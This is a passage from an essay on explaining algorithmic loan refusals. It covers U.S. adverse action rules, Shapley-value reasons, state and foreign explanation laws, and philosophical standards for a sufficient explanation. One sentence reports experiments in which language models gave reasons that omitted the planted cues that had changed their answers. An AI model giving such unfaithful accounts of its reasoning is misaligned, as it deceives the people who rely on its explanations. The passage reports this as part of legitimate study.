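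For a scorecard that adds up points, Shapley values give exactly these differences from the average. The loan model is harder because the missed payment and high debt share 30 points, but a lender could plausibly use Shapley values there as well. The table applies both of the CFPB's reference groups to the refused applicant. People with only a missed payment have the lowest passing score, 60. The last row describes a lender that specialises in debt consolidation. All its applicants have high debt, half have a short time in the job, and half, independently, have a missed payment.

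| The applicant compared with | J | M | D | Reasons in the notice, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People just above the pass mark | −10 | 0 | −30 | Debt, time in job |
| All applicants, with the eight kinds equally common | −5 | −21.25 | −11.25 | Missed payment, debt, time in job |
| All applicants of the debt consolidation lender | −5 | −25 | 0 | Missed payment, time in job |

High debt is the first reason, the second reason or not a reason, depending on the row, although the formula, the applicant and her score stay the same. The lender can get these results without an unusual method because it can choose between the CFPB's two groups, and the second group depends on who happens to apply.

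The first row raises the most difficult legal problem. The notice omits the missed payment because the people just above the pass mark have one too. But she would have got the loan if she had not missed that payment, so it is hard to deny that it was a principal reason, which a lender must not omit. The official interpretation does not cover cases where an approved method produces this result. This problem was probably uncommon when lenders used simple scorecards with many factors.

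The notice in the first row, however, is the best of the three for an applicant who wants to know what to change, because debt and time in the job are the two things she can change. It is the worst if the missed payment is a mistake in her records, because it gives her no reason to check them. Congress's two aims, correcting errors and improving one's credit, can therefore require different reference groups.

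### Two circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB addressed black-box models in two circulars, which explain how it interprets the law. Circular 2022-03 (Federal Register, 2022) concludes that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence. A footnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

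The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses vague reasons for credit decisions. If an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason to give her, even if the lender believed that her profession predicted her income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, it would probably have to name the type of business or goods rather than just "purchasing history". In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission had accused the credit card company CompuCredit of making such cuts because customers had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

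The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026, and there is no sign that the CFPB has reinstated them since.

The circulars created no duties of their own, so withdrawing them removed none. The ban on ticking the closest box and the requirement to name the factors actually scored come from Regulation B and its official interpretation, which remain in force. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments concern indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not adverse action notices.

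Losing the footnote on post-hoc explanations matters because the regulation doesn't mention validating them. A court could still infer a requirement to validate them from the word "accurately", because a lender that has never tested its SHAP values against the model has little basis for calling the reasons accurate. But without the circular, an applicant would have to persuade the court of this herself.

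Enforcement has also weakened. The CFPB said in the withdrawal notice that it would limit its enforcement to what the law strictly requires, but state attorneys general, bank regulators and applicants can still act. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets has criticised one of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for an AI framework that ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons.

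The amendment on indirect discrimination removed Regulation B's "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a neutral rule that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Even if a notice accurately names such a rule as the reason for a refusal, the applicant would now find it harder to challenge the rule under the ECOA. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the amendments in October 2026.

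### Disputes over actual notices

Public evidence about the notices people receive comes mostly from individual disputes. In the best-known, *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a car finance company refused an applicant credit and told him that his credit references were insufficient. A federal appeals court held that this did not adequately explain the refusal. The case did not involve AI, but a lender could easily make the same mistake by describing a model's features in phrases that are too general.

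In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general about its automated underwriting. The attorney general mainly alleged that Earnest had failed to guard against unfair outcomes for Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, but also objected to the reasons in its denial notices. The case shows that states can police these notices while the CFPB holds back, although a settlement does not prove the allegations.

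Such cases cannot show how often notices are wrong. An applicant sees only her own letter and cannot compare it with the model. A regulator could take a sample of notices, rerun the model without each stated reason and count how often the score hardly changed. It could also recalculate the reasons using the other permitted reference group. If many notices then listed different reasons, the choice of group would matter for real borrowers, not just in a constructed example.

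### Colorado and California

Two states have written broader rules, and in both of them 1 January 2027 is the key date.

Colorado passed its AI law in 2024, postponed it, then amended it and postponed it again. The original version would have required companies to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how far AI had contributed to it. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from January the amended version will require banks to clearly disclose that they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If they deny someone a loan or a new account, they will have to show that person all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct mistakes.

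The right to see the data would fill a gap in the federal notice. If the missed payment in the loan applicant's file is a mistake, she would see it even if the lender's list of reasons left it out. But she would still need the federal notice to learn which items, such as her debt, payment history or time in the job, counted against her. If the model uses hundreds of inputs, a full list could also be hard for most people to check. State officials have since specified who must comply. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Department of Law's rules expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services.

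California's rules are part of the regulations under its consumer privacy act, which the state completed in September 2025. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people two sets of things:

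- Before using the technology, the business must explain its purpose, how it works, and the person's rights to opt out and to ask for information.
- Afterwards, if the person asks, the business must explain the logic that produced the output about her and how it used that output in the decision.

The business can withhold trade secrets. It also doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to change the decision.

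California's rules require more than the ECOA, since a description of the logic should show how the factors led to the output, not merely name them. But loan applicants may benefit little, because the state's privacy act exempts personal data covered by the federal law on financial privacy, including most of what people submit when they apply to a lender for a personal loan. The rules are likely to matter more to job applicants and tenants, who have a right to notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if the decision used a consumer report, but no equivalent of the ECOA's statement of reasons.

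### South Korea, China, Quebec and the United Kingdom

Other countries have mostly put explanation duties into general laws on AI or personal data. The table compares four of them.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Required content | Exceptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, Articles 3 and 34 | "High-impact" AI, which includes loan screening and hiring | People whose safety or basic rights the AI significantly affects | The main criteria behind the result, as far as technically feasible | AI used only for defence or national security | The science ministry can order corrections and fine those who ignore the order up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
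| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An automated decision with a major effect on a person's rights and interests | That person, on request | An explanation, which the law does not define | None in the article | The person can reject a decision made only by automated means, and can sue if the company refuses her request |
| Quebec: private-sector privacy act as amended by Law 25, section 12.1 | Any decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal data | The person concerned: notice in every case, details on request | The data used, the reasons, the principal factors and parameters, and the right to correct the data | None for minor decisions | The person can put her case to an employee able to review the decision; the regulator can impose penalties |
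| United Kingdom: UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A to 22D, after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | The person concerned | Information about the decision and, on request, about the logic involved | National security and other data protection exemptions | Human intervention, a chance to contest the decision, and a complaint to the regulator or a court |

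Quebec requires the most detail. Section 12.1, in force since September 2023, covers both the reasons and the "parameters" that led to the decision, a word that might include the points in the lender's formula. The law also applies however minor the decision is, so someone automatically refused a small discount by an online shop has the same right as someone refused a mortgage. But it applies only if the decision was exclusively automated. A lender in Montreal could avoid the duty by having an employee genuinely decide each case with the model's help, whereas a lender in New York would have to give reasons either way.

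South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires an explanation only as far as one is technically feasible, so a company whose neural network is hard to explain may owe its customers less of an explanation. Under the ECOA, according to the American circulars, the same difficulty does not excuse a company from explaining its decisions. The Korean approach allows companies to use more accurate models where no good explanation exists, but it also weakens their incentive to choose models they can explain. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

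Older laws give a Korean loan applicant better options. The country's credit information act lets her ask about the result of an automated credit assessment, its main criteria and the information behind it. She can then submit information in her favour, have errors corrected and request a new assessment. If the refused applicant's missed payment had been recorded by mistake, she could use the explanation to get the record corrected and her credit reassessed.

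China's article, in force since November 2021, is the least specific about what an explanation must contain. A lender could answer a request with "your credit history" and claim to have explained its decision, and a court or regulator would have to decide whether that was enough. The applicant can also refuse to accept a decision made solely by automated means. This right may be more useful than a vague explanation, although a human reviewer who follows the same scoring rules would probably reject the application too.

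The UK's new articles took effect in February 2026. The old rule, inherited from the EU, allowed significant automated decisions only in a few situations. Companies can now make them more freely if they provide the safeguards in the table, though stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The law does not specify what "information about" a decision must include. The right of access still covers meaningful information about the logic involved, and its wording is nearly identical to the text that the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. British courts may take that judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU. It is therefore uncertain whether a refused applicant in the UK is entitled to an explanation of her own result, as she would be in the EU.

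## Proposed standards for a sufficient explanation

Lawmakers have mostly required explanations to be "meaningful", "specific" or "clear" and left it to others to decide when one is good enough. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed at least five standards. Depending on the standard, an explanation must let someone predict what the model will do, find and challenge errors, learn what to change to get a different decision, or check that the explanation is true, or it must show that the decision was right. An explanation of the loan refusal can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

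### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy. AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Miller drew four main conclusions:

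- People want contrasts. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil.
- People select. They rarely expect a complete list of causes, and pick one or two, partly under the influence of cognitive biases.
- Causes satisfy people more than probabilities do. A statistical pattern is a poor explanation unless a cause for the pattern comes with it.
- Explaining is social. People fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

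A foil works much like a reference point. Suppose the lender approved the applicant's brother, whose only mark against him was a missed payment. If she asks why it refused her and not him, the answer is her debt and her short time in the job, either of which would have been enough. Suppose it also approved a colleague whose only problem was high debt. If she asks why it refused her and not the colleague, the answer is her missed payment. An applicant who only asks "Why did you refuse me?" has not named a foil, so the lender can choose one for her.

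Miller's conclusions describe the explanations people are used to, which do not always serve them. A letter that names one cause and fits the reader's beliefs will seem natural even if it is unfaithful to the model. The claim about contrast is also disputed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks traditional theories can handle those that are. The paper still recommends contrastive explanations for AI, because explaining one case is easier than explaining a whole model.

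### Good for which purpose

According to the pragmatic view in philosophy, the quality of an explanation depends on the question and the purpose as well as the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes an influential version that Bas van Fraassen published in 1980. In his account, a why-question specifies an event, a set of alternatives to it, and a "relevance relation", which is the kind of information the questioner wants. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know what bent it, or what purpose its shape serves in a power station.

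Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation, so an astrologer could "explain" the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) raises a similar problem for AI. If the only goal were to make cancer doctors trust a diagnostic system, hypnotising them would count as a good explanation.

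The problem mostly disappears if the recipient's interests determine only which question the explanation answers. The applicant can choose whether to be compared with her brother or her colleague, but the model determines which marks made the difference. A good explanation must then be true, though her purpose can make one true explanation better than another. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) instead proposes relaxing the requirement that explanations be true, because many machine learning models make it impossible to meet, and seeking understanding through simpler, approximate models. An approximation may well give a student a useful picture of a model, but it is riskier for an applicant, who needs it to be right about her own case.

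In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) use the pragmatic view to define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences its purpose requires. They cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. Clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They did not need it to explain what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause.

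This definition leaves the choice of purpose open, and the five standards differ mainly in the purpose they put first.

### Understanding: predicting the model

A person can know many facts about something without understanding it. Nyrup and Robinson describe someone who has learned from a textbook that computers need stored programs and that overheating breaks components, but who cannot work out why a particular computer has stopped. If understanding is the ability to draw such conclusions, researchers can test whether an explanation has produced it by asking recipients to predict the model's decisions in other cases. This standard is attractive because nobody has to guess the recipients' questions in advance, since recipients who can predict the model can answer those questions themselves.

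Suppose the refused applicant knows that the threshold is 55 and that someone with no marks scores 80. She receives one short explanation and infers the most obvious rule from it.

| Explanation | Rule she might infer | Right about the other seven kinds of applicant | Wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of −10, −35 and −15 | Subtract these from 80 | 6 | Missed payment only |
| "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you" | The lender refuses everyone with a missed payment | 6 | Missed payment only |
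| "Your missed payment and high debt were enough for a refusal" | The lender refuses only people with both | 6 | Missed payment and short time in the job |

Each rule predicts six of the seven cases correctly but fails on one that matters to her. If she stayed in her job and paid off her debt, the missed payment would be the only mark against her and the lender would approve her. Based on either of the first two rules, she would expect a refusal and see no point in trying. Based on the third, she would expect a loan as soon as she had paid off the debt, but the lender would refuse her again. A test that counts all predictions equally would give the three explanations the same score and miss both problems.

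The ability to predict a model is also no guarantee that people will use it well, as the experiments with apartment prices showed.

### Contestability: finding an error and challenging it

The EU's Court of Justice connected the right to an explanation with a person's ability to contest the decision. One way to test whether an explanation helps someone do that is to put a mistake in their file and see whether the explanation leads them to it. Suppose the applicant's file is wrong about both her job and her debt. An explanation that names only the missed payment and the debt would lead her to the mistake about her debt but not the one about her job. She would have her debt corrected, score 50 and still not get the loan.

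The rules behind a decision can be wrong, as well as the records. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none, although he was qualified. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that applicants without such a father would have done the same. Most people who learn which feature counted against them don't know enough to see what is wrong with using it. For example, an employer that rejects people with low credit scores may be treating the score as a sign of trustworthiness. Applicants can object that it is a poor sign only if they know that this was the employer's reason.

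Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that even Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations, conceded that contesting a decision probably requires knowing the logic behind it. A general account of the rules can be more useful for this than an account of one decision. Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian government system for detecting welfare overpayments. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for only six months appeared to have earned money in the other six, and the system issued many mistaken debt notices. Anyone who knew the method could see this flaw without checking individual calculations.

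Contestability is less useful to an applicant whose records are correct and whose lender applied defensible rules. It is also of little use unless someone has the authority to change the decision.

### Actionability: knowing what to change

An applicant with nothing to contest may care most about what to do next. In an Australian survey, rejected job applicants chose this kind of information from a list more often than any other. Requiring it is also the easiest standard to test, because the lender can run the model with the recommended changes and then ask whether the applicant can make them.

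Selbst and Barocas accept that such advice is valuable but consider the goal limited, because it teaches people a system's rules without addressing whether those rules are fair. In their view, it also shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people it affects. For example, a lender that penalised everyone in a poor neighbourhood could truthfully tell applicants that moving would improve their chances.

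Another weakness of this standard is that no explanation could meet it for people without recourse, although they have at least as much reason to want an explanation as people who have recourse.

People may also mistake advice on changing a model's output for advice on improving their situation. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) warns that an action can change the output without improving anything else. An applicant who hides her debt for a month gets a higher score but is no more likely to repay. Vredenburgh would therefore tell people what generally helps borrowers repay, in addition to the lender's rules. Such advice would be harder to game, but the lender would need research on what causes people to repay, which a model that predicts repayment does not provide.

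### Verifiability: checking that the account is true

All of these benefits depend on the explanation being true. Recipients usually can't tell whether it is, so an independent person with access to the model must be able to confirm or disprove it.

Sheh and Monteath do not require every explanation to be true. When a service robot does something surprising, they think an explanation its user can easily accept may be better than a true one, provided it fits the robot's behaviour in the situations the user is likely to see. They want the true reason when an explanation is used to investigate failures or check legal compliance. Lenders should also give the true reason for refusing a loan, because the applicant may spend years acting on what the lender tells her.

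One objection, drawn from the argument about adversarial settings, is that a checker with enough access to verify the explanation could learn more by testing the model directly. That is a good reason for a regulator to test models, but the applicant still needs to know whether she can rely on her letter. A more serious limitation is that a true explanation can pass every check and still give her nothing she can act on, as with "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you."

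### Justification: showing that the decision was right

Suppose the applicant can predict every decision, has found no errors in her records and knows what to change, and an auditor has confirmed the formula. She can still ask why high debt should subtract 30 points when combined with a missed payment but none otherwise. Describing a rule does not justify it, yet Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI is meant to help people assess whether a decision is justified.

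Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, which people cannot follow, from "nonintuitive" models, whose rules people can follow but cannot make sense of. Explanation techniques help only with the first problem. When a model linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, doctors could see at once that something was wrong. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, in Selbst and Barocas's hypothetical, doctors could not have dismissed the pattern as an error, but they could not have explained it either. Much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns that people would not have thought of, and intuition is a poor guide to those patterns. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

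Górski argues that a technical explanation of a consumer credit decision is not enough without a legal justification. The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to disclose which neurons fired while she decided the case. If she relied on an expert, she cannot just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials followed automated risk assessments because, in Górski's phrase, the "computer said so", and the tools contributed to discrimination against families.

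The main danger is that a written explanation can leave out what influenced the decision. Górski acknowledges that this can happen with judges, whose decisions may owe something to bias or intuition that their written reasons don't mention. If a model refused the applicant because of her neighbourhood, the lender could still write a legally sound letter about her missed payment and her debt. Górski suggests that language models could draft such letters, with logical rules to help prevent errors, but calls the likely results "seemingly convincing". In the experiments with planted cues, language models often gave reasons that left out what had changed their answers.

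One safeguard would be to require that a lender's reasons hold for all its decisions. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant, "We do not lend to people who have missed a payment," but approves others whose only mark against them is a missed payment. An auditor could find this inconsistency by comparing cases, but the applicant could not, so she would depend on someone else to check the lender's reason.

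### The moral case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to an explanation, whatever the law requires. In one example, Washington, D.C. introduced a system in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find no one to explain why.

The argument begins with an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities:

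- Representation: people can have their interests taken into account when an institution makes its rules.
- Agency: they can plan ahead and meet the requirements.
- Accountability: they can have mistakes and unfair decisions corrected afterwards.

This interest is especially important in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid. To establish a right, Vredenburgh must also show that explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do, and without too great a burden. The burden is harder to address because detailed explanations are accurate but few people can use them, simple ones may leave out what matters, and writing a personal one for everybody would be too expensive. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free help from experts. The institution could still use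 a complex model to make decisions and explain them with simpler rules.

Separating the two brings back the problem of faithfulness. The lender might publish a simple rule, that it refuses anyone with at least two marks, which is correct for seven of the eight kinds of applicant. An applicant with high debt and a short time in the job would read the rule and not apply, although the lender would have approved her. Vredenburgh accepts that the rules may be only approximately true, but holds that false explanations are useless or harmful. Whether an approximation is good enough therefore depends on whom it misleads.

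Other philosophers base the duty to explain on political power or on dignity. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the use of governing power, which opaque systems may make impossible. This argument applies more clearly to a benefits office than to a lender. Selbst and Barocas take dignity seriously and cite Tom Tyler's finding that people may accept an unfavourable outcome more readily if they consider the procedure fair. But Selbst and Barocas note that dignity gives little guidance on what kind of explanation to provide.

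### The case against a general right

In *No right to an explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They do not deny that explanations can be valuable, but according to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they find a general right often unnecessary, infeasible or misdirected.

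Medicine provides a strong case against requiring explanations everywhere. David Weinberger and Alex John London argue that such a requirement would lead hospitals to choose simpler, less accurate models, and that patients would die as a result. Nyrup and Robinson describe a model that predicts, with 88% accuracy on new data, whether patients will regain consciousness after a brain injury. Among the patients who later recovered, doctors had scored eight so low that their families could legally have withdrawn life support. The model correctly predicted recovery for seven of those eight. Its developers say it is interpretable, but if only an unexplainable model could do this, insisting on an explanation would be hard to defend. Researchers dispute how often accuracy and explainability conflict.

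Another objection is that explanations distract from better safeguards. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale think other tools in the GDPR could do more to hold companies accountable. To find out whether a lender discriminates, a regulator can compare the lender's decisions across thousands of applicants, which an explanation of a single decision would not allow.

The sceptics are right that explanations should not be the main protection against discrimination, but testing outcomes can leave individual errors uncorrected. An audit might find that 1% of a lender's records contain a serious mistake without identifying the applicants affected. If a record wrongly shows a missed payment, the applicant is probably the only person who knows that she never missed one, and she has little reason to say so unless someone tells her that the payment record mattered.

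### Five explanations of the loan refusal

The table applies the five standards to the Shapley list, the sufficient reason, the full formula and the two possible counterfactuals. The Shapley list comes with the applicant's score and its reference point, someone with no marks. For understanding, the table shows how many of the other seven kinds of applicant have outcomes that a reader could deduce with certainty from the explanation. For verifiability, it shows how many more cases a checker would have to run through the model.

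| What the lender tells her | Understanding | Contestability | Actionability | Verifiability | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley list: −10, −35, −15 | No: settles 1 | Partly: names all three records, but not which corrections would help | No | Yes: 7 cases | No |
| Counterfactual: no missed payment | No: settles 1 | Partly: payment record only | No: it is in the past | Yes: 1 case | No |
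| Counterfactual: longer in the job and low debt | No: settles 1 | Partly: job and debt only | Yes | Yes: 1 case | No |
| Sufficient reason: missed payment and high debt | No: settles 1 | Partly: payment and debt only | No: may mislead her | Yes: 1 case | No |
| Full formula | Yes: settles 7 | Yes for records, partly for rules | Yes, with some arithmetic | Yes: 7 cases | No |

The formula does best, but mainly because this model is so small. The answers on verifiability also assume a checker with access to the model, which the applicant doesn't have. In a model with thirty yes/no features, a counterfactual would still take one query to check. Without a solver, a sufficient reason with two features could take about 268 million, because the other 28 features can vary freely. (Checking that the reason contains nothing unnecessary takes further queries, even in the small model.)

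None of the five justifies the refusal. To justify it, the lender would have to add something from outside the model, such as evidence that past borrowers with both a missed payment and high debt defaulted far more often than those with only one. The lender would also have to show that it may lawfully use this information.

### Whether one explanation can serve everyone

Two of the explanations in the table work much better together. Suppose the lender writes, "We would have approved you without the missed payment. We would also have approved you with both a longer time in the job and low debt, but not with only one of the two." If the applicant also knows that removing a mark never counts against anyone, she can work out the decision for all eight kinds of applicant. She learns which corrections would reverse the refusal and what she can do if her record has no errors. A checker needs to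 run only four cases to test the lender's statement.

This is rarely possible with real models, which can have far more counterfactuals than anyone would read. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes the trade-off between brevity and completeness in explanations, and notes that adjusting it by hand for each audience may be impractical. Even a complete letter would answer only the applicant's questions, and Górski concludes that no single explanation can suit everyone who needs one.

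A layered explanation is meant to avoid the conflict. The lender could put a few counterfactuals in the letter, provide the scoring rules on request, and give the regulator the model, the training data and the evidence behind the rules. Each person could stop at the layer with the answer they needed. This is probably the best available compromise. The Court of Justice takes a similar approach to trade secrets, allowing an authority or court to see material that the applicant does not.

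With a layered explanation, the lender still decides which counterfactuals to include. The content of the first layer matters most because many people will read only that one. The layers can also contradict each other if different teams produce them with different methods. Zhong proposes recording the source, assumptions and limitations of each claim in an explanation, which would let an auditor trace a sentence in the letter back to the model. Zhong acknowledges that such a record does not establish that the explanation is faithful or that anyone has understood it.

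An explanation could also be a conversation. As *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* points out, people naturally adapt their explanations to what the listener knows. The applicant could ask "What if I only pay off the debt?" and get an answer about her own case. But she would have to know what to ask, and someone who believes her debt did not matter will not ask about it.

### Whether sufficiency can be measured

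Researchers can measure four of the standards separately by counting correct predictions, planted errors that people find, applicants who succeed after following advice, and claims that pass an independent check. They can't measure justification this way because it involves disputes about values, such as whether it is fair for a lender to count a missed payment from ten years ago. A survey could measure how many people accept the lender's reasons, but people might accept bad ones.

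*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) proposes a single measure of how far an explanation helps the listener achieve their goals. The measure is positive only if the explanation helped, so it accounts for harm that the separate tests can miss. For example, a true explanation can lead the applicant to spend two years paying off her debt only to be refused again. Although she has less debt, she may be worse off in her search for a loan than if she had been refused without explanation. But the measure requires knowing the listener's goals, and it leaves out everyone else's. A regulator may want the lender to disclose something that is of no use to this applicant but would expose unfair treatment of others.

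Combining the five standards into one score would require weights, and people who disagree about what makes an explanation sufficient would also disagree about the weights. A lender's false explanation could still get a high average if it was easy to understand and act on. A minimum for each standard would prevent this, though someone would have to set the minimums and decide which standards apply to which decisions.

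Deeks (2019) argues that judges are well placed to decide what counts as a sufficient explanation because they can work out case by case what each legal setting needs. A court reviewing a loan refusal can ask what the applicant was trying to do and whether the lender's letter let her do it, without first defining sufficiency for every case. But courts see only the disputes people bring to them. Applicants may complain about a vague explanation but have no reason to complain about a false one that convinces them, so the worst explanations may be the least likely to reach a judge.
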